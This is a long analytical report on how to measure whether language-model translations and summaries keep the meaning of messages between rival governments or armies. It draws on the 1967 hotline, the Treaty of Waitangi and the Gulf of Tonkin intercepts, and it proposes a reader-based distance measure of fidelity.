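# Measuring whether language models preserve meaning when they translate or summarize messages between rival parties

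## How messages pass between rivals, and where language models come in

When two governments, armies or litigants do not share a language, someone has to carry messages between them. For most of history that was a person, such as an interpreter at the table, a translator in a ministry, or sometimes a diplomat from a third country who repeated in one capital what he had heard in another. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, can now do much of this work in seconds, and governments have begun to use them. Finding out whether such a program preserves the meaning of a message is a practical problem, and it is harder when the parties are rivals, who have more to lose from a bad version and less chance of clearing it up afterwards.

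In this report, the source is the original message, and the target is its version in the other language. A rendering is any translation, spoken interpretation, paraphrase or summary of a message. Fidelity is how well a rendering keeps the meaning of the source.

### Who carries the words

In high diplomacy each party normally brings its own interpreter, who knows her principal's positions and habits of speech and can quietly point out when the other side's interpreter has softened something. But because she depends on her employer, she may also distort what is said. *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, June 2026) reports that local interpreters in the Vietnam War altered translations to avoid upsetting the Americans who employed them. A party can instead rely on the opponent's interpreter, as the US envoy Steve Witkoff did with Vladimir Putin,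 according to the American Translators Association's *Trump Envoy Relied on Kremlin Interpreter in Meetings with Putin* (2025). A mediator's staff can also carry the messages, which helps when the parties will not sit in one room, but a mediator wants a deal and so has a reason to soften what each side says.

A machine is usually not the neutral fourth option it looks like, because somebody chose the model, runs it and writes its instructions. A translation program on one delegation's laptop is in much the same position as that delegation's interpreter, except that it has no professional reputation to protect.

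The form of the rendering matters as much as who makes it. A translator of written text can go back to a sentence, look up a treaty term and ask a colleague. A consecutive interpreter waits for the speaker to pause, then renders the passage from memory and notes. A simultaneous interpreter talks a few seconds behind the speaker and often has to begin a sentence before hearing how it ends. In sight translation, someone reads a document in one language and says it aloud in another. Paraphrase and summary are looser still, because the person carrying the message tries to pass on only what matters in it and decides what that is. Mediators paraphrase or summarize much of the time.

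### What makes a channel adversarial

In September 2025, US Army medical staff spent a week in Luanda with Angola's military health service and tested a translation app on their phones. A nurse quoted in *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps* (Simkins, 2025) said people talked as in any conversation, then gave each other time to read the translation. If the app garbled a sentence, a puzzled look would probably have been enough to get it corrected, since the nurse and the Angolan counterpart wanted the same thing and each assumed the other meant well.

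A channel is adversarial when the parties' interests are opposed and each expects bad faith from the other. Errors in such a channel tend to go uncorrected. A translation or summary that is more hostile than the original matches what the recipient already believed, so they have no reason to question it. Asking "did you really mean that?" may also look weak or insulting.

A small misunderstanding arose on the Washington–Moscow hotline during its first week of serious use, in the Six Day War of June 1967. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the comments of Llewellyn Thompson, a US ambassador who was in the White House Situation Room during the crisis and later went through the messages with a National Security Council aide. President Johnson's first message to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, began "Comrade Kosygin", apparently because American operators had asked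 their Moscow counterparts for the proper form of address and used the answer. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was joking or making fun of them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, guessed what had happened. Nobody raised the confusion on the line, and Thompson heard about it only when he and Dobrynin talked afterwards.

Rivals can also exploit confusion over wording, which friends seldom try to do. On 6 June Johnson proposed a resolution calling for a cease-fire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in that time the Soviet representative at the United Nations agreed to a cease-fire without a withdrawal. Thompson recalled that Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. Everyone in the Situation Room nonetheless agreed to take advantage of the mistake, and Johnson used his next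 message to try to secure the shorter text. The mix-up was between Moscow and its representative, but a careless translation would have given Washington the same opportunity.

### The hotline of 1963

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the two governments signed in Geneva on 20 June of that year, set up the line for "use in time of emergency". It carried text by telegraph, not voice. Paragraph 3 of the annex specified that messages from Moscow to Washington would be in Russian and messages from Washington to Moscow in English. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment that could print the sender's language.

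That paragraph does not assign the job of translating. In practice the job fell to the receiver, who had only the foreign text in hand. The archival notes to Kosygin's messages show how it worked. For the message of 8 June 1967, Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of the State Department's documents, gives these times:

| Step | Washington time |
|---|---|
| Moscow transmits the Russian text | 9:48 a.m. |
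| Washington receives it | 10:15 a.m. |
| Sight translation | 10:28 a.m. |
| The President receives the message | 10:31 a.m. |
| Rough translation | 10:34 a.m. |
| Final, official translation | 12:35 p.m. |

According to the time in Thompson's file, Johnson's reply went out at 11:00, an hour and a half before the official translation existed. The exchange two days later was even faster. According to the note in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, the Russian text arrived at 8:52 a.m., a sight translation was ready at 9:00, the President had the message at 9:05, and his answer left at 9:30. In that message, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take steps, "including military", if Israel did not stop its attack on Syria. Thompson personally checked the Russian to make sure those two words were there.

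He could do that because the original text had come over the wire, which is the main advantage of the arrangement. The sender cannot slant the translation, and the receiver, who badly needs to know what the message says, keeps the original to argue over. The drawback is that the sender never learns which English words the President read.

In other channels, the sender translates the message. In January 1967 North Vietnam set out its terms for talks with the United States, and *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 3*, the American history of that contact, quotes the key passage in Hanoi's own "unofficial translation" into English. A sender who translates controls the tone of both versions, and calling the English version unofficial lets the sender disown it later.

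The most natural place for a language model in the hotline procedure would be the sight translation, which took eight minutes on one day and thirteen on the other. Speed matters most at that step. On 8 June, the message reached the President three minutes before the rough translation was ready, so the sight translation was the only English version that existed.

### How a language model produces a translation

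Machine translation is older than language models. Early systems applied hand-written grammar rules and a word list. Later ones picked the most likely match from a large collection of past translations, and in 2016 Google Translate moved to neural networks that process a whole sentence at a time. Unlike these systems, a language model is not built specifically to translate. It can translate because its training text covered many languages, including passages that appear in more than one, and because its developers then trained it to follow instructions.

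To translate or summarize a message with a language model, an operator writes an instruction and pastes the source text below it. Bansal, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, used a single sentence that named the two languages and asked for the translation on one line, without explanations. The program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, based on all the tokens so far, then adds one to the text and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. At a setting called temperature zero, which Bansal and colleagues used, it takes the most probable token each time. At higher settings it picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same message can come out differently on each run. The GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential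 Non-Determinism*, a blog post by a practitioner, describes a word that changed from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" between runs.

The source affects all of those probabilities, so the result is usually a translation rather than an unrelated paragraph. But no step in the procedure checks the finished target against the source. Suppose the source means "We will not move our forces before 1 March". A rendering that loses the "not", or has "after" for "before", reads just as well in English. A recipient who cannot read the source can judge whether the target is fluent but not whether it is accurate. The bad grammar of older systems at least put readers on their guard. An operator can tell a current model to draft, compare and revise before it answers, which catches some errors, but the model generates the comparison by the same procedure as the draft. A fluent mistranslation may be a critical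 error, meaning one that could lead the recipient to a seriously wrong belief or action.

How far to trust the output also depends on the language and the direction of translation. Bansal and colleagues ran two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on pandemic-related sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. They treated 30 points as the threshold for a usable translation. Both models scored about 50 into Brazilian Portuguese. From Persian into English they scored 38 and 40, but from English into Persian only about 26. Into Khmer they scored under 10, which counts as almost useless on the researchers' scale. Some of the Khmer gap is probably an artefact, since Khmer does not put spaces between words and BLEU depends on counting them. Both models are also several generations old now. Even so, one party to a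 conversation may be getting much worse translations than the other. For Kanuri, a West African language, the models replied that they could not translate it, which was more useful to the reader than a fluent guess.

The instruction given to a language model deserves as much attention as the model itself. An operator can ask for a formal tone, a fixed glossary, a three-sentence summary or something "more diplomatic", and the model will easily produce any of these from the same source. This flexibility appeals to busy ministries, but it also means that the instruction affects the wording of the message, and the recipient normally never sees that instruction.

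### What ministries, armies and courts do now

The US State Department's use of AI is the best documented of any foreign ministry's. Its internal chatbot, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to Smith (2026), *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. The department allows sensitive material in StateChat but nothing classified, Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) reports. That restriction should keep out the most delicate exchanges with rivals. Staff have used the chatbot to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyze diplomatic cables, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI*. The clearest official mention of translation is in the department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), which describes a pilot that digitized, translated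 and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents to track lease liabilities for new accounting rules. A Belfer Center essay (2025) claims that diplomats now use AI every day and that it helps them summarize documents, translate and draft bilateral agreements, but this is one writer's general description and includes no usage figures.

Other diplomats have mostly talked about the limits of these tools. Grigory Karasin, a Russian senator and former ambassador to London, said in October 2026 that AI will not be able to replace interpreters in diplomatic negotiations, as the Russian state outlet RT reported in *Сенатор Карасин* (2026). A month later, a candidate for UN Secretary-General said that AI can help diplomats translate documents but cannot fully replace human contact in talks, according to RT's *Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов* (2026). Both draw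 the line between written documents and spoken negotiation, but the hotline shows that written messages can be dangerous too.

Armed forces have a more pressing motive, a shortage of linguists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that fewer than 500 people across the three British services had professional proficiency in a foreign language in 2016, the latest figure it could find. NATO began limited AI translation between English and French in September 2023, and the US Army has offered a contract for software to cover lesser-known Indo-Pacific languages. The institute concludes that the technology is good enough for low-stakes work but not for war. It cites bias in the training text, languages with too little training text, the time humans need to correct translations, speech recognition errors caused by accents, and grammar and cultural context that do not carry over. It also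 quotes the head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps' language school, who said in 2025 that the war in Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work.

The analysis is an argument for hiring linguists, and its evidence is mixed. Some of it concerns machine translation in the Bosnian War and a phrase device used in Iraq, neither of which resembles a current model, and the claim that AI can't cope with Korean word order looks dated. The points about scarce training data and missing context are better supported. Bansal and colleagues found the effect of scarce data in their own scores, and NATO's AI translation department conceded that AI can't handle the "political or historical context" of a text.

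Official plans for the courts of England and Wales still rely on human interpreters. A letter of 22 January 2026 from the courts minister, reproduced by EIN (2026), describes new interpreting contracts from October 2026, with trainee schemes and annual pay rises tied to inflation. The Ministry of Justice has a courtroom AI pilot, but the Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes it as transcription. A government-commissioned review by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson may go further. According to a newspaper article by Knowles (2026), *'Use AI translators' for foreign accused*, the review suggested that suspects who cannot understand English use AI chatbots to give evidence.

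Lenta.ru's *Оценена возможность замены переводчиков ИИ* (2026) reported on 3 December that Google's Gemini 4 Live Translate interprets speech almost without delay. The article also includes an objection from Mark Bernardini, a working translator, that such systems often choose the most common word on the internet over the one that fits the conversation.

The State Department's figures count users and hours saved, not translations, and include no error rate for translated text. None of the officials quoted here described a case in which a model's translation went to a rival government, or came from one, without a linguist reading it first. That may be because it does not happen, or because nobody talks about it. Even for medical emergencies, where secrecy is not an obstacle, Bansal and colleagues found that the use of commercial translation tools is "not well documented". A government that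 sends its message in its own language, as both sides did on the hotline, cannot know whether a linguist or a model produced the version that the other side's leader reads.

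## What it means for a translation to keep the meaning

Before judging the version of a message that reaches a leader, an evaluator has to decide what it should have kept. People who use interpreters want fidelity above all, but few of them could define it. Moody (2011), in *What is a Faithful Interpretation?*, describes a survey from the 1990s in which 201 people at interpreted conferences ranked faithfulness to the original first among an interpreter's duties. He also notes that the code of ethics of the international association of conference interpreters did not mention accuracy. Translation theorists have defined fidelity, but they disagree about the definition.

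### Three theories of a good translation

In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked with Bible translators, distinguishes two aims. A translator aiming at formal equivalence matches the source piece by piece, with a noun for a noun and a sentence for a sentence, and adds notes where the result puzzles the reader. A translator aiming at dynamic equivalence wants new readers to have the same relation to the message as the first readers did, in words that someone at home in both cultures would recognize as "just the way we would say it." Nida illustrates the difference with a line from Paul's letter to the Romans. A formal version has "greet one another with a holy kiss", with a footnote explaining that Christians of the time greeted each other that way. J. B. Phillips's dynamic version has "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

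The German scholar Hans Vermeer thought that both aims depended on the purpose of the translation, which he called its skopos, from the Greek word for aim. In *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, first published in German in 1984, Reiß and Vermeer (2014) sum up the rule as "the end justifies the means". They apply it to the first chapter of Genesis. If the purpose is to produce a magical text, the translator should reproduce the sound of the words even if their sense is lost. If the purpose is a beautiful text, it should meet the target culture's standards of beauty. If the purpose is an informative text, the sense comes first. None of these is the only correct translation. Fidelity to the source still counts in their theory, but it ranks below purpose and below the requirement that the translation make sense to its own readers.

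In *Fidelity in translation*, Daniel Gile (2026), who studies and teaches interpreting, holds that a translator should by default keep the Message, which is roughly what the speaker wants to get across. Three kinds of secondary information accompany it. Some of it guides the listener through the statement. Some is there because the language or culture requires it, as when a Russian past-tense verb shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The rest gives away something about the speaker, such as where she grew up. A translator has more freedom with all three kinds than with the Message.

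Suppose a king's office writes to a foreign president: "His Majesty has graciously consented to read your letter." At home this formula opens every royal reply, and nobody finds it condescending. The translator could keep it word for word, or write "The King has read your letter" or "The King was glad to have your letter".

The first version is right by the standard of formal equivalence, and a footnote can explain the formula. It is wrong by the standard of dynamic equivalence, because the president would feel a snub that readers at home would not, so the second version is better. In skopos theory, the answer depends on who ordered the translation. An intelligence service that studies the court wants the first version, and a mediator trying to save the talks could defend the third. In Gile's account, the second version keeps the Message and drops only what court custom required, while the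 third adds a feeling the king never expressed.

Skopos theory, which judges a translation by its purpose, probably describes these channels best, since every translator works for somebody. An instruction to a language model to make a message "more diplomatic" is a skopos. But the theory is a weak standard for rivals, because one party can set the purpose without telling the other. Reiß and Vermeer also count a communication as successful as long as nobody protests, but a lack of protest proves little between rivals. In 1967 the Russians wondered whether "Comrade Kosygin" was an insult, but they did not protest over the hotline. Christiane Nord, who translated Reiß and Vermeer's book into English, has added a duty of loyalty to everyone involved, including the author and the readers, which partly fixes these problems.

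For messages between rival parties, the best starting point is Nida's comparison between readers of the original and readers of the translation. The comparison should cover only how the two groups understand the message, not whether they like, believe or obey it.

### Words, acts and effects

That restriction comes from speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin founded and John Searle developed. Abbaschian (2026) summarizes the theory's three-way distinction in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. The locutionary act is what a speaker literally says. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary effect is what the utterance brings about in the listener.

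The sentence "The bridge will close on Friday" has the same literal content whoever says it, but speakers can use it to do different things. It is a notice when it comes from an engineer, a promise when it is said to a mayor who has begged for the closure, and possibly a threat when it comes from a general facing enemy troops on the far bank. Its effect can also vary, since the troops may leave or may rush reinforcements across on Thursday. Listeners can understand every word and still mistake a threat for a notice, and a translation can cause this mistake even if every word is correct.

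Searle distinguished an utterance's propositional content, the state of affairs it describes, from its illocutionary force. "You will withdraw your patrols", "Withdraw your patrols" and "Will you withdraw your patrols?" have the same content but differ in force. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) describes Searle's five classes of illocutionary acts. Assertives state that something is so. Directives try to get the listener to do something. Commissives, which include promises, threats and offers, commit the speaker to a future action. Expressives convey a feeling, as apologies do. Declarations change a state of affairs by themselves, as a declaration of war does when the right official makes it. If a translation turns "We will not cross the river" into "We do not expect to cross the river", the content barely changes, but the commissive becomes an assertive and the speaker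 no longer makes a promise.

Acts of the same class also differ in strength. Šekrst and Karlić show how a speaker can soften "Turn the music down" by adding "please", by asking "Could you turn the music down?", or by only hinting at the request with a remark that the music is too loud. A literal translation of the hint into a language whose speakers don't hint that way keeps the remark but loses the request. Mistranslating a single word can also make a request stronger, as when the French *demander*, which means to ask, becomes the English *demand*. Nida lists this pair among the false friends that translators working between related languages can mistake for equivalents.

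The effect on the listener is the one layer of meaning that a translator should not try to guarantee. If a general recognizes a translated threat as a threat and laughs at it, the translation is still good.

### Six components of fidelity

For messages between rivals, a workable definition has six parts. The invented message below shows how a rendering can lose one of them at a time:

*We have moved two battalions to the river. We ask you to withdraw your patrols by 1 March. If you do not, we will reconsider the cease-fire. We remain ready to meet.*

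| Component | What a rendering must keep | A rendering that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who does what, where, when and how many | "We have moved three battalions to the river." |
| Force | The act that the speaker performs | "Please tell us whether you will withdraw your patrols by 1 March." |
| Firmness and tone | How strongly the words commit the speaker, and how courteous or hostile they are | "If you do not, we may reconsider the cease-fire." |
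| Ambiguity | The readings that the wording leaves open | "If you do not, we will end the cease-fire." |
| Completeness | Everything in the source, with nothing added | The last sentence is missing. |
| Equal treatment | The same standard for both sides' messages | Visible only across several messages |

The translation in the second row keeps the date and the patrols but turns the request into a question. In the fourth row, "reconsider" could have meant renegotiating the terms or abandoning them, and the translator chose one meaning for the writer.

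A translator can treat two parties unequally even when each translation is acceptable on its own. For example, the target language might have two fair equivalents for "reconsider", one slightly gentler than the other. If a translator always uses the gentler word for one government and the harsher word for the other, a reviewer would find no error in any single letter, but after twenty letters one side would look reasonable and the other belligerent. Conversely, a translator who cuts the closing courtesies from both sides' letters treats them equally but leaves every translation incomplete.

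The components overlap. "We will end the cease-fire" is both firmer and less ambiguous than the original, and omitting a sentence also omits its facts. The list is still useful because different errors need different checks. A second reader can quickly catch "three battalions" by looking at the source, but needs some knowledge of the negotiation to notice that "reconsider" was deliberately vague.

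Some of these demands go against normal professional practice. Moody reports that Jean Herbert, writing in 1952, thought a consecutive interpreter could skip repetitions and hesitations, finish in about three-quarters of the speaker's time, and still be faithful. That is sensible advice for most conference speeches, but in a hostile exchange, the other side may most want to know that a minister said something twice or hesitated before saying it. Nida warns that translators who try too hard to be unambiguous make a plain message sound like a legal document. His objection is to the style, but between rivals, removing ambiguity can also change the policy the message conveys.

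Faults can also build up when a message passes through several AI assistants. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant removes the ambiguity by assuming the more serious of the two. The ministry's own assistant then changes the letter's force by treating a query as an order. Finally, a summary leaves out the hedges, which makes the message firmer, and the minister who reads it concludes that the matter is urgent. The names and places could be correct throughout. Each step is an ordinary mistake, and at no step does anyone have an obvious reason to stop and ask.

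### The distance between two sets of readers

We can compare readers formally by asking two groups the same question about one message, such as "What is the writer doing in the second sentence?" One group reads the source and the other reads the target. Both groups are equally competent and informed, meaning they are fluent in the language they read and know both the dispute and the conventions of diplomatic writing. Readers within a group will not all give the same answer. $P$ is the distribution of answers among source readers, and $Q$ is the distribution among target readers. Fidelity falls as the distance between $P$ and $Q$ grows.

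A simple measure of that distance is total variation distance:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r} |P(r) - Q(r)|$$

Here $r$ runs over the possible readings. The result is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for each reading. The sum is halved because a shift from one reading to another changes the shares of both, so it is counted twice. The result is 0 when the two groups read the message identically and 1 when they have no reading in common.

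Suppose the translator renders "We ask you to withdraw your patrols" with a verb that lies somewhere between asking and demanding, and the readers answer like this:

| Reading | Readers of the source | Readers of the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| A demand | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| A question | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the distance is 0.4, meaning that 40 of every 100 target readers would have to change their answers for the two groups to match. If fidelity is 1 minus the distance, the rendering scores 0.6 on force. The same procedure works for the other components of a single message, with a different question for each. It also detects lost ambiguity, where source readers split between two readings but target readers all choose one. Keeping the scores separate makes sense because an average would let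 perfect dates make up for a threat that the translation added.

A message to a head of government usually has one reader who matters, so the distribution estimates how likely that reader is to interpret the message each way. If the question is whether the message announces an attack, even a distance of 0.05 can mean a one-in-twenty chance of a war scare that the source would not have caused.

The formula treats any two readings as equally different, so mistaking a request for a demand counts as much as mistaking it for a declaration of war. An analyst can fix this by assigning a weight to each kind of confusion. The distance also has no direction, so a shift towards hostility gets the same score as an equal shift towards politeness. To judge whether a model treats both parties equally, an analyst must also know which way each side's messages moved. Small groups of readers add noise as well.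 If a message is equally open to two readings, and 20 people read the source and another 20 read a flawless translation, the measured distance will average about 0.13 by chance alone.

Abbaschian builds a related model, which follows a meaning through eight stages, from the speaker's intention to the listener's reconstruction of it. He counts a divergence as a misunderstanding only when its effect on what people do passes a threshold. A test of translations needs such a threshold too, or it will count every minor difference between readers' interpretations as a failure.

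### Objections to the definition

Some philosophers would say that the translator has nothing to be faithful to. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The word may mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing will not decide between them, because whoever points at one points at the others. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, was that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers ever say and do and still conflict, with no fact to settle which is right.

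Most of Quine's objection doesn't affect the distance formula, because the formula compares what readers answer and would do, which is the only evidence Quine allowed. Two translation manuals that produced the same answers to every question would get the same score, and the difference between them would harm no government. The objection still applies to the questionnaire, because somebody has to translate the questions and the possible answers, and the Russian for "a demand" may not mean quite the same as the English. Concrete questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. "If you do nothing, what will they do on 2 March?" leaves less room for rival translations than "Is this a threat?"

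A more practical worry is that no neutral reader exists to say what the source means. *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation* (Gile, 1999) offers good evidence for this. Gile took three minutes of an English speech on street children, given at UNESCO, with its French interpretation, and asked professional interpreters, translation teachers, students and others to mark the errors and omissions. Many of them also rated the fidelity from 1 to 5. People within the same group disagreed widely, and professional interpreters were generally more lenient than everyone else. The number of errors a person found had no clear relation to the rating they gave. Gile concluded that a verdict from one assessor or a very small group may be very unreliable. He used a single speech and mostly small groups, so the size of the disagreement could be different elsewhere.

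The definition does not need a neutral reader, however, because it treats disagreement as part of what is measured. If a message divides its readers, a good translation should divide the new readers in the same way. To see how much disagreement is normal, one can split the source readers into two groups and compute the distance between them. There is reason to suspect that a translation changed the meaning only if the distance between its readers and the source readers is clearly larger than this baseline.

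Partisanship is harder to deal with. If officials of one country read the source and officials of its rival read the translation, the distance between their readings will reflect their distrust as well as the translator's errors. One way around this is to recruit all the readers from the recipient's side. Those who know the sender's language read the original and the others read the translation, so both groups bring the same suspicions. Whoever runs the test must still choose which side's readers to use, and should explain that choice.

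The formula compares how readers of the source and readers of the translation understand a message. It leaves out the speaker, who may have meant something that no reader of the source would guess. Johnson apparently meant "Comrade Kosygin" as a courtesy. A perfect translation would have kept the awkwardness and scored a distance of zero, but the Russians would still have been puzzled.

Fidelity and mutual understanding are different goals, and keeping them apart shows whose mistake it was. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

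$$d(\text{intended}, \text{target}) \le d(\text{intended}, \text{source}) + d(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

The gap between what the speaker intended and what the foreign reader understands is never larger than the drafting gap plus the translation gap. The speaker's own staff are responsible for the drafting gap. A translator who silently repairs the speaker's blunder may bring the two sides closer, but she is guessing at the speaker's intention, and the recipient will treat her guess as the speaker's word. Reiß and Vermeer advise the translator to consult the author where possible, and in a dangerous exchange that is the better course. A language model that simply returns a finished translation skips this step, so an operator who wants such queries has to build them into the procedure.

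### The Treaty of Waitangi

All of this assumes that the target language has some way of saying what the source says. On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in northern New Zealand, Captain William Hobson signed a treaty for the British Crown with between 43 and 46 Māori chiefs, or rangatira. The missionary Henry Williams had translated the English draft into Māori. By the end of the year more than 500 Māori had signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text, according to *Signing of te Tiriti* by the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims under the treaty.

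In the first article of the English text, the chiefs cede "sovereignty". The Tribunal explains that the word had no direct equivalent in Māori society, where chiefs held full authority, or mana, over land and resources on behalf of their communities. Williams translated it as *kawanatanga*, which the Tribunal describes as a transliteration of "governance". Māori knew the word from the New Testament, in connection with figures like Pontius Pilate, and they called the Governor of New South Wales *Kawana*. Both men governed on behalf of a higher ruler.

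The English and Māori versions of the second article also differ. In English the Queen guarantees Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, which is a promise about property. The Māori text promises *rangatiratanga*, the authority of chiefs, over their lands and treasured things. A chief who read the first two articles in Māori could reasonably conclude that the Queen would have a governor while he himself remained a chief. The English version also gives the Crown an "exclusive right of Preemption", so that Māori could sell land to nobody else. In the Māori version the chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at negotiated prices, but the text does not clearly make her right exclusive.

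Nobody polled the signatories, but the distance formula would have shown a gap between British officials and chiefs on who had the last word in a dispute on a chief's own land. Nearly all the officials would have said the Crown, and many of the chiefs would have named themselves. In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed that February had not ceded sovereignty.

The lack of an equivalent word does not excuse the result. The linguist Jerrold Katz held, against Quine, that whatever people can say in one natural language they can say in another. *Meaningfulness, the unsaid and translatability* (2015) takes the compromise position that nearly everything can be translated if the text is allowed to become more complicated. Williams could have written a Māori sentence saying that the Queen's officers would be able to overrule any chief, on any matter, for ever. He could also have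 used a shorter wording, *kingitanga* and *mana*, which had stood for "sovereign power and authority" five years earlier in his Māori translation of the Declaration of Independence of the northern chiefs. Either choice might have lost Hobson his signatures. NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, raises the possibility that Williams chose certain words to win Māori agreement, and notes that he thought Māori would fare best under the British.

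If the purpose was to get the treaty signed, the translation was good by the skopos rule. It also passed the test of protest at first, but protests began later and have not stopped. Since 1975 an act of Parliament has required the Tribunal to decide issues raised by the differences between the texts.

A test of whether a translation keeps the meaning should cover everything that reached the recipient, including the translator's answers to questions about what a word meant. Williams and the chiefs spent much of the night before the signing talking about the treaty, and NZHistory suggests that this discussion may have mattered more at the time than the written differences. But the chiefs did not hear a clearer account than the one they signed. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* describes an explanation that dwelt on the benefits and on a personal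 bond with Queen Victoria, and played down how absolute the transfer of authority was. Comparing the two documents word by word would miss this explanation.

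## Negations, numbers, names and roles

The factual content of a message, which Searle called its propositional content, covers who does what to whom, where, when, in what quantity, on what condition, and whether it happens at all. Factual errors are easier to prove than errors of tone, because two honest readers will normally agree on whether the number in the source is 14 or 40. Factual errors are also easy to make, since one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

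Suppose one commander sends another this message during a ceasefire:

*On Sunday your patrol fired on ours at Velmar. We lost 14 men. If you leave the bridge by 6 May, we will not return fire.*

| Error | Faulty rendering | What the recipient now believes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | "If you leave the bridge by 6 May, we will return fire." | Withdrawing will bring an attack. |
| Added negation | "On Sunday your patrol did not fire on ours." | The sender clears the recipient of blame. |
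| Wrong number | "We lost 40 men." | The sender has far more to avenge. |
| Wrong date | "If you leave the bridge by 5 June" | There is a month to spare. |
| Swapped name | "at Kesten" | There was a clash somewhere else. |
| Exchanged actor and target | "On Sunday our patrol fired on yours." | The sender admits to the attack. |
| Dropped condition | "We will not return fire." | The sender will hold back whatever happens. |
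| Invented content | "We lost 14 men and a helicopter." | The fight was bigger than reported. |

The wrong date could come from a translator who reads 6/5 in the American order. The dropped condition is also an omission, but it belongs here because it turns an offer to trade into an offer to give something for nothing.

The recipient can check some of these errors. A commander knows where his own patrol was on Sunday and will notice the wrong town, although he may think the sender lied rather than suspect the translation. He can't check the last sentence this way because it is about the future, so if the translation drops its "not" or its "if", he may not find out until the shooting starts.

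### Two comrades or two ships

Several of these errors occurred together in August 1964, in the American handling of intercepted North Vietnamese messages. On 2 August, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack and fired at objects on their radar. President Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and Congress then gave him broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia. Robert Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2005, concluded that there was no second attack. The North Vietnamese navy spent the night of the reported attack salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

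The trouble began when a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of an order about "military operations" and warned the destroyers of an operation planned against them. The order named no target, so the post had invented that detail. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long movement, and a Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines took the same order to be about refuelling a damaged boat. Its report went out with a lower priority, about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

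Later that night San Miguel intercepted another message and translated part of it as "We sacrificed two comrades but all are brave and recognize our obligation." The NSA translated the same part as "We sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay." In San Miguel's version the North Vietnamese shot at two planes and damaged at least one, but in the NSA's they shot down two and damaged a third. Hanyok could not establish how "comrades" became "ships", because the Vietnamese text is missing from the agency's files. He cites the historian Edwin Moise, who thought that a Vietnamese sentence about losing two comrades could hardly be taken to mean two ships.

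The NSA had also joined two separate messages, which Hanyok considers "the most troublesome" fault in this translation. The message about comrades probably referred to the fighting on 2 August. The other, which San Miguel reported four minutes later, described enemy aircraft falling into the sea, and Hanyok thinks its writers had seen American flares or starshells. Together, the messages looked like a report on a battle that had just ended. A checker comparing the English with the Vietnamese sentence by sentence could have caught the error "ships" but might have missed the merger, since every sentence came from a real message.

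A third intercept lost its condition when it was summarized. San Miguel's version read "When you meet the enemy T333 must mobilize", an order to a torpedo boat about a possible future clash. An NSA summary changed this to "Khoai had met the enemy" and presented it as further confirmation of the attack. Khoai was probably the squadron's commander.

Hanyok's main charge, however, is that the NSA reported selectively, leaving nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its reports on the incident, including those about the salvage work. Its October 1964 chronology used six of 59 relevant reports, and all six could suggest hostile intent. He does consider the merged translation crucial in convincing the Johnson administration, since it supplied two of the five pieces of evidence that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, relied on.

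In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director accepted that there had been no attack and found Hanyok's argument about the merger convincing, but he disputed the charge of selection and denied that anyone had skewed the evidence. He pointed out that the doubt over the disputed word had reached the president. Johnson's memoirs support him on this point, quoting the phrase as "two comrades" and adding that experts thought it could mean two boats or two men. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok answered that San Miguel's full translation and the Vietnamese text were the only numbered reports missing from the record.

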